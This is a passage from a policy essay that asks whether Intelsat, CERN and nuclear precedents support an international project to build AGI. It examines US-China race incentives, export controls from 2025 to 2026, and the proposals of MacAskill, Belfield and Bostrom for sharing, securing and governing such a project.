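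Leaders also have to believe in the dangers. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has argued, in a statement quoted by Arbel and Tokson, that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs the risk of AI that does not quite do what people intend. A government that thinks this way may recognise AI's military value and still give little weight to the risk of losing control of it. The danger of concentrated power may not deter leaders either, since they might expect to hold that power themselves.

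Even a cautious and well-informed government might race if it distrusted its rival. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If Washington considers both outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. Holding back becomes the better choice only if monitoring or some other assurance lowers the chance of China building it to below 10 percent.

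Biological weapons suggest another reason for caution. Like superintelligence, they can harm the state that makes them, because a disease it releases may infect its own people. That danger should have made restraint easier, but the Soviet Union still violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

The trust dilemma weakens the survivorship objection's assumption that decisive stakes always work against agreement. But Katzke and Futerman argue for mutual restraint, whereas the members of a joint project would build the system together. That could reduce their fear that a rival would build it first, but the risk of losing control would remain, and they would have to decide who held the finished system. Fearon, who does not expect AI to be decisive between nuclear powers, also thinks the United States and China share an interest in keeping AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons from terrorists.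 Cooperation on that would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than CERN.

### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

American and Chinese policy suggests that both governments consider AI strategically important, but there is little sign that either treats it as decisive. When the United States alone had the atomic bomb in 1946, it put atomic research under government control and stopped sharing secrets even with Britain. Neither country has treated AI this way, and companies in both still sell access to their models abroad. The comparison has limits, because outsiders might not see a secret government project, and secrecy offers less protection when a rival is only months behind.

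Official statements differ on whether AI would be militarily decisive. The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 describes a race for "global dominance" in AI and says the winner will gain "broad economic and military benefits", which is well short of claiming that the winner could defeat everyone else. Vice President J. D. Vance went further, warning that a pause in AI development could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Arbel and Tokson, who collect these statements, show that politicians and lobbyists also use the race to argue against regulation, so some of the statements may not reflect what the speakers believe about military power.

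The American controls on AI chips are the best evidence that a government fears what a rival could do with AI. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on chip sales to foreign data centres run by third parties. It restricts sales to such data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The five are Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). The aim was to stop Chinese customers from using data centres there remotely.

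The rule makes American companies give up or delay chip sales, even to friendly countries, whereas an ordinary commercial policy would encourage them to sell more. That suggests a security motive, but a government that wanted only a general technological lead would have reason to do the same, just as the United States once withheld civilian satellite technology to protect Intelsat. The government also required licences in the five countries rather than banning sales outright. The timing may also be partly political, since the rule followed what CBS News called an Nvidia scandal (*After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, 2026) and came as President Trump prepared for talks with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

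That same month the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). This fits the historical pattern of allies cooperating against a rival, but protecting technology is much less demanding than developing it jointly.

China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 look more like a mixture of trade and security policy. They would add 40 technologies to an existing list, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. The inclusion of solar power suggests that a technology need not be militarily decisive to be listed. The draft would ban exports of the core technology behind models trained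 on sensitive state data, and behind AI agents used in national defence and central government. Any government would probably want to protect those, whether or not it thought AI was militarily decisive.

China's proposed export controls would still let foreign customers use restricted Chinese models over the internet, and would exempt technology that companies had already made public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could use a model without learning how to build it, much as Intelsat's members could buy a rocket launch without access to the rocket's design. A government that considered these models militarily decisive would be unlikely to let companies rent them to foreigners, though it might be keeping stronger ones to itself. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026)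 describes the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country. A government would say this even if it were untrue, but the list also covers biomedicine and solar technology, which makes the description fairly plausible.

The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is an even weaker sign of belief in decisive AI. Hegseth announced the command in September 2026 to unite the armed forces' scattered drone programmes, and an internal memo says it should begin operating by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes its mission as building "cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do. This plan to buy large numbers of cheap drones shows that the Pentagon expects autonomous weapons to matter a great deal in ordinary warfare,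 but a drone command does not need superintelligence or even the most capable AI models.

Hegseth named the effort Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army, though Vincent notes that France eventually won the Hundred Years' War.

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November 2026, but we can infer almost nothing about military decisiveness from their absence. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, France, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised to work towards common methods for testing models, to share warnings about serious incidents and to be able to shut models down. They did not agree to share their models or to limit what anyone could build.

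A government that expected AI to win wars might refuse to sign because outside testing could expose its abilities. But one that disliked regulation would refuse too, and the American government had spent 2025 removing rules on AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions even though his government did not sign. China's reasons are less clear. The two governments may also prefer to deal with each other directly, since they had agreed after Xi's visit to the United States to begin talks on AI (China Money Network, *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology*, 2026).

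## Can the precedents still guide an AI project if the stakes differ?

MacAskill and Hadshar concede the main premise of the survivorship objection. They accept that the United States might be less willing to share AGI because of its military uses, and that export law could obstruct sharing even among governments that wanted it. They still consider Intelsat a usable model, for reasons that vary greatly in strength. They argue that the project could have few members, with different levels of access. They also argue that the gains would be much larger than those from satellites, that most uses would be commercial, and that the United States needs its allies more than it did in the 1960s.

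### Fewer members, with unequal access

The "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, so a project confined to them would start with some trust and working rules for handling secrets. This is probably the best of the replies, because it fits the history of nuclear weapons, in which only allied governments built decisive technology together.

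A project of five allies avoids the objection because it doesn't assume that rivals would share a decisive technology. But Forethought acknowledges that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war. Allies may also refuse to share, as the United States did when it shut Britain out of atomic research in 1946.

Under tiered access, a few founders would see all of the technology and a larger group would see less. Belfield describes two ways to give the larger group access. Its members could use the model over the internet, or the project could send a copy to a licensed company or agency in each country. He compares the project to a central enrichment plant that ships reactor fuel to power stations.

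Intelsat is an awkward precedent for tiered membership. By Forethought's own account, European governments joined mainly to get access to the technology and a say in running the system, and they did get the technology, except for rockets. An AI project that let outer members use a model without learning how it worked would withhold much of what attracted the Europeans. Some countries might accept that, as the American operators of Urenco's sealed centrifuges do, but a country with only online access can lose it suddenly.

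### Larger gains

Forethought values the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion, and argues that states will agree more easily when even a small fraction of the benefits is worth a great deal. This is convincing for a small ally, which would find it hard to turn down 1 percent of $600 billion. But the United States most needs persuading, and the larger market also increases what it could earn alone.

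Suppose, with invented numbers, that a joint project would be worth 110 and an American one 100. The United States will want at least 100 of the 110, or 91 percent, which leaves at most 9 percent for everyone else. If both values were a thousand times larger, the percentages would be the same. If delays and leaks cut the value of the joint project to 95, the United States would do better alone, and scaling up both values would not change that.

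Larger gains help more when people's wants can be satisfied. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that if AI produced astronomical wealth, a tiny share would satisfy almost any material want. But he adds that many actors have positional preferences: they care about having more than others. Military security is largely positional, because a state whose forces double in strength is no safer if its rival's forces triple. The argument that larger gains help therefore applies to AI's economic benefits but hardly at all to its military ones.

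### Dependence on allies for chips

The United States could have built a satellite system with its own technology, but for advanced AI chips it relies on TSMC, which makes them in Taiwan, and on ASML, a Dutch company whose machines TSMC needs. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item that the main nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Allies that the United States excluded could in principle start their own project, combining Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Belfield thinks this would be a distant second-best for them, partly because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence.

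Suppliers have real leverage, but they usually get money rather than votes. American companies already buy AI chips that depend on Dutch and Taiwanese suppliers without giving either government any control over their models. Even Belgium, which supplied uranium to the United States, did not at first get American atomic information in return in 1947.

The allies' leverage may also be temporary. Forethought expects it to shrink if the United States builds a domestic chip industry, or once the country owns enough chips to develop AGI. And allies with more bargaining power might hold out for better terms, which would slow the talks.

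### Can a civilian part be split off?

People will probably use AI mostly for commercial purposes, as they did satellites. But the share of civilian traffic mattered less for Intelsat than governments' ability to leave out the most sensitive technology. They shared telephone circuits and kept rockets and military satellites to themselves, much as CERN's founders built an accelerator and left out a nuclear reactor.

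Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in a frontier model. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software can probably find them in an air-defence network. Bostrom thinks that a very capable general system could contribute greatly to military success even if nobody designed it for war. He also raises the possibility that AI could make one country's economy grow much faster than its rivals', in which case its military power would probably pull ahead as well. A joint project could therefore upset the balance of power even if it barred all military use of its models.

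The project could still try to control who does what with a model. It could keep the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and let customers use the model only through a monitored connection. Belfield would have inspectors check that licensed users neither copied the model nor retrained it to do something dangerous. Forethought hopes that AI might do some of this monitoring, and that nations might share more willingly if AI turned out to help defenders more than attackers.

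Such controls could work well against a company or a small state. They would do much less to restrain the government that hosts the data centres, and other governments would have most reason to fear that government's military advantage.

A closer equivalent of CERN's accelerator would be a jointly funded project that builds no frontier models. Governments could fund research on testing AI systems and keeping them under control, or a computing centre for medicine and climate science. CERN and ITER are fairly good precedents for such a project. But it would be much smaller than the joint development of AGI that MacAskill and Hadshar have in mind, and it would leave the race to build AGI unchanged.

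### How large is the American lead today?

Intelsat came together quickly partly because Europe could not build a rival system. Whether the United States has a comparable lead in AI depends on whether we compare models or computing power.

The lead in models is short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For each one, it finds when a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

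Other measures give a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers can't look up. The difference suggests that public benchmarks make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. As Raschka points out, laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the frontier could be further ahead.

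The lead in computing power is much larger. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a site in Inner Mongolia that is among China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

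Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects 141,000 for early 2028. If 81,000 is 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, and Horinger in 2028 would have an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

Comparing two data centres can mislead, because countries spread their chips differently. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the United States has five times China's total AI computing capacity, far less than the fourteen to one ratio between these two sites. But China will struggle to close the gap with its own chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and blame American export controls for much of the difficulty. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei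 smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the fast memory that AI chips need, its output in 2028 would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

So the United States holds a position in AI hardware similar to the one it held in satellites in 1964, but its position in models is weaker. A government that stayed out of Intelsat had no satellites of its own to fall back on, whereas one that stays out of an AI project can download a model a few months old and adapt it. The United States therefore can't demand as much in return for membership, but it can still offer chips, which countries need in large numbers to train models or run them at scale.

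The comparison is weaker in China's case. Its developers have come within a few months of the best public models despite having far fewer chips, so Beijing has little reason to accept a junior role in an American project. The Soviet Union turned down such a role in Intelsat even though it was much further behind the United States than China is now.

### What Intelsat supports in MacAskill's 2026 plan

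Defenders can drop the feasibility claim and keep the design claim. MacAskill comes close to this position in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he calls work in progress. He tentatively thinks an international project is feasible and desirable, but he is more confident that someone should work out a good version in advance, in case political opinion suddenly shifts.

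MacAskill's plan has nine founding members: the Five Eyes, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their part in making chips. Although TSMC is in Taiwan, he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan could join later. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would receive 10 percent, and other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent.

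Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, about 50 times as many as GPT-4 took, by Belfield's figures. The project would also have to check that the model could not automate much of AI research.

| Provision in the 2026 plan | Intelsat precedent |
|---|---|
| US majority, with a higher threshold for major decisions | Yes |
| Small founding group, with others joining later | Yes |
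| Private companies build the technology under contract | Yes |
| Interim agreement that members later renegotiate | Yes, but with an earlier deadline |
| Ban on frontier training outside the project | Partial: the US refused help to rival systems, but some countries built them |
| No AI trade with countries that break the ban | No |
| Half of the computing power outside the US, with kill switches | No |
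| Encrypted weights, divided among the founders | No |

The provisions taken from Intelsat cover the ordinary business of a joint venture, such as who pays, who votes and who gets the contracts. Those without a precedent guard against a member cheating or seizing the technology. MacAskill includes the kill switches and divided weights specifically to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once AGI exists. Intelsat's members needed nothing similar, because a country would have gained very little by seizing a ground station. The design claim therefore holds, but mostly for the parts of the project where military stakes matter least.

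The ban on outside training is the largest departure from the precedents. Governments could join Intelsat while their armed forces built separate satellites. MacAskill's ban, as worded, would stop a member's defence ministry from training its own frontier model without permission. That would remove the option that probably made Intelsat acceptable. The nearest precedent for such a monopoly is the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, which failed.

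Even the provisions backed by Intelsat's example may work differently for AI. Intelsat's European members accepted a weak position at first because they expected to be stronger when the agreement came up for renegotiation. MacAskill would postpone the permanent agreement until as late as five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States might be so far ahead that its partners could not hold it to any promise. Forethought had already noted in 2025 that a country that expects its dominance to grow has less reason to trade away its later influence.

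The voting rules also need care, because they could let the United States reach two-thirds of the votes alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds AGI and when to release a model, would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. If every share carried a vote, the United States, with 52 percent, would need another 14.7 percent, slightly more than the 12.5 percent it needed in Intelsat. But shares that companies own carry no votes. If companies bought all of the 23 percent on sale, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77, or 67.5 percent.

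The other founders would have only the six-of-nine rule, but the draft treaty at the end of Forethought's proposal omits it. MacAskill warns that many of his specifics are probably wrong, so the omission may be an oversight. It would be easy to fix but would matter a great deal to Germany or Japan.

MacAskill thinks the United States would join to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. How much the savings matter depends on the forecast for training costs. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, about 150 times what Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028.

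If the benefits were not enough, allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China, or stop their citizens from working on American projects. Some countries might threaten cyber attacks or strikes on data centres. MacAskill admits such threats are very unlikely today. But he argues governments would behave very differently if they believed that AGI was close and that whoever lacked it might lose all power. He thinks this belief would make an international project more likely, but doubts American leaders will come to hold it.

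This argument reverses the survivorship objection by treating fear of a decisive technology as a reason to share it. Fear might have that effect on the weaker countries. For the leader, it is also a reason to hurry, and threats from allies against its data centres would not make it trust them more.

### Would a joint project spread the technology?

Adding members increases the number of people who could leak or steal the technology. Bostrom considers this a serious weakness of a CERN for AGI. Its staff would come from many countries, perhaps with diplomatic protection, and it would have to prevent espionage, which basic physics projects never had to do. The two closest nuclear cases, the Manhattan Project and Urenco, both lost important designs to insiders.

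If each of nine founders held a complete copy of the model and had a 5 percent chance each year of losing it to a spy, the chance of at least one copy leaking in a given year would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single country. The inputs are invented, and the calculation treats the nine risks as independent.

Dividing the model's weights among the founders reverses the result. In MacAskill's plan, each of the nine founders would hold an encrypted part, and at least six would have to cooperate to unlock the model. A spy would need to steal the parts held by six countries in the same year, and the chance of that is roughly one in a million.

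The real risk would be much higher, because the project has to unlock a model to run it and a thief could steal it then. MacAskill proposes the scheme only "if technically feasible". The scheme also protects only the finished model, so an AI researcher could still leave with a training method.

Belfield would deal with this by putting the computers in the United States under the protection of its security services. Staff might face intrusive vetting and travel restrictions, and work in windowless rooms without their own phones. He expects this to slow research and make recruiting harder. MacAskill wants half of the computing power abroad so that the United States can't seize all of it. Both precautions are reasonable, but they conflict, because spreading the data centres to restrain the project's leader gives outsiders more places to break into.

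Defenders can also argue that a joint project would limit the spread of AI, because members with access to a shared model would have less reason to build their own and perhaps publish it. That seems plausible for middle-sized countries. But some spread may be desirable. Forethought would like to share many AI technologies widely, to keep power from concentrating, and restrict only a small class that favours attackers, but it leaves open how a project could do both.

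### An allied project first, agreements with rivals later

Belfield's alternative, an allied partnership, is less like Intelsat. The United States would probably make the decisions after consulting its allies, who would have no formal votes. They could complain, or leave and take their money and chips with them. The arrangement is less attractive to allies than MacAskill's plan but requires less of the United States. It also resembles how the country already runs joint weapons programmes, so it needs less extrapolation from precedent.

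The partnership would begin with one training run and expand if that went well, much as CERN built larger accelerators over time. Later, private developers would join because the project would get the most advanced chips before anyone else. Belfield expects agreements with adversaries only after that, and those agreements would cover monitoring rather than membership.

Belfield thinks a partnership would reassure China more than a purely American project would. A president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack with AI if allies and companies had to know about it. The partners would also have to tell one another when a training run was starting and how much computing power it would use, and they could pass some of that information to Beijing. As the project grew more expensive, a member would be less likely to be hiding another one of the same size.

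This order of events matches the historical record, but China would have to wait while its rivals extended their lead and then negotiate from a weaker position. The Soviet Union refused a similar sequence in 1946. Belfield accepts that China could feel threatened, and hopes verification would be enough to reassure it.

### Open global investment

Bostrom's open global investment model would need no new international organisation. One or more companies would develop AGI, regulated by their host government, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Even a rival such as China could own a stake, perhaps up to 20 percent. He considers the present arrangement a rough approximation of this model, so it would be much quicker to set up than a treaty.

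He also thinks property rights would protect foreigners better than a treaty. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, and he cites the 1946 act that cut Britain off from the technology it had helped develop. But the American constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, and foreign shareholders can sue.

This plan avoids any feasibility claim based on CERN or Intelsat, but its evidence also comes from a limited range of cases. The good record of American property rights comes mostly from assets that nobody considered militarily decisive. Bostrom's examples of the US government overriding those rights come from emergencies. It cancelled promises to pay debts in gold during the Depression, and Japanese Americans it interned during the Second World War lost property. He also notes that it can block foreign investment in defence companies,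 or limit foreign shareholders' votes and access to information. If AI became militarily decisive, officials would have strong reasons to treat AI companies the same way.

A foreign government might then get compensation, or even keep its dividends, and still have no access to AGI. Money would be a poor substitute for access if the government's concern was military. Bostrom admits that China would probably continue its own programme whatever shares it owned, and claims only that owning them might make it less desperate to win. That is fairly believable, but a joint project among allies would offer China even less than shares would.

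### Red lines and an inspectorate

Some campaigners would drop the idea of a joint project and ask governments to agree on red lines, things that no AI developer may do or build. An agency modelled on the IAEA would check compliance. In their view, the main obstacle to safe AI is a lack of enforcement and political will, which another laboratory would not supply. They think the kind of joint project governments might realistically fund would do little for safety.

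Red lines have some political support. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and China's premier, Li Qiang, has said there should be a line that AI development must not cross. Red lines would also require rivals to restrain themselves without sharing anything, and historically restraint seems to have been easier than sharing.

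But its supporters choose precedents much as advocates of a CERN for AI do. They often cite the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out gases that damage the ozone layer. It worked very well, but those gases had almost no military importance. The nuclear precedent has more similar stakes, but it does not fit the plan to agree on rules now and create the inspectorate later. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty eleven years later, so an agency with limited powers came before the main prohibition. An AI agency could also start with limited powers, testing models for governments that asked, but inspectors would still need a way to check what a rival's data centres were doing without learning its other secrets.
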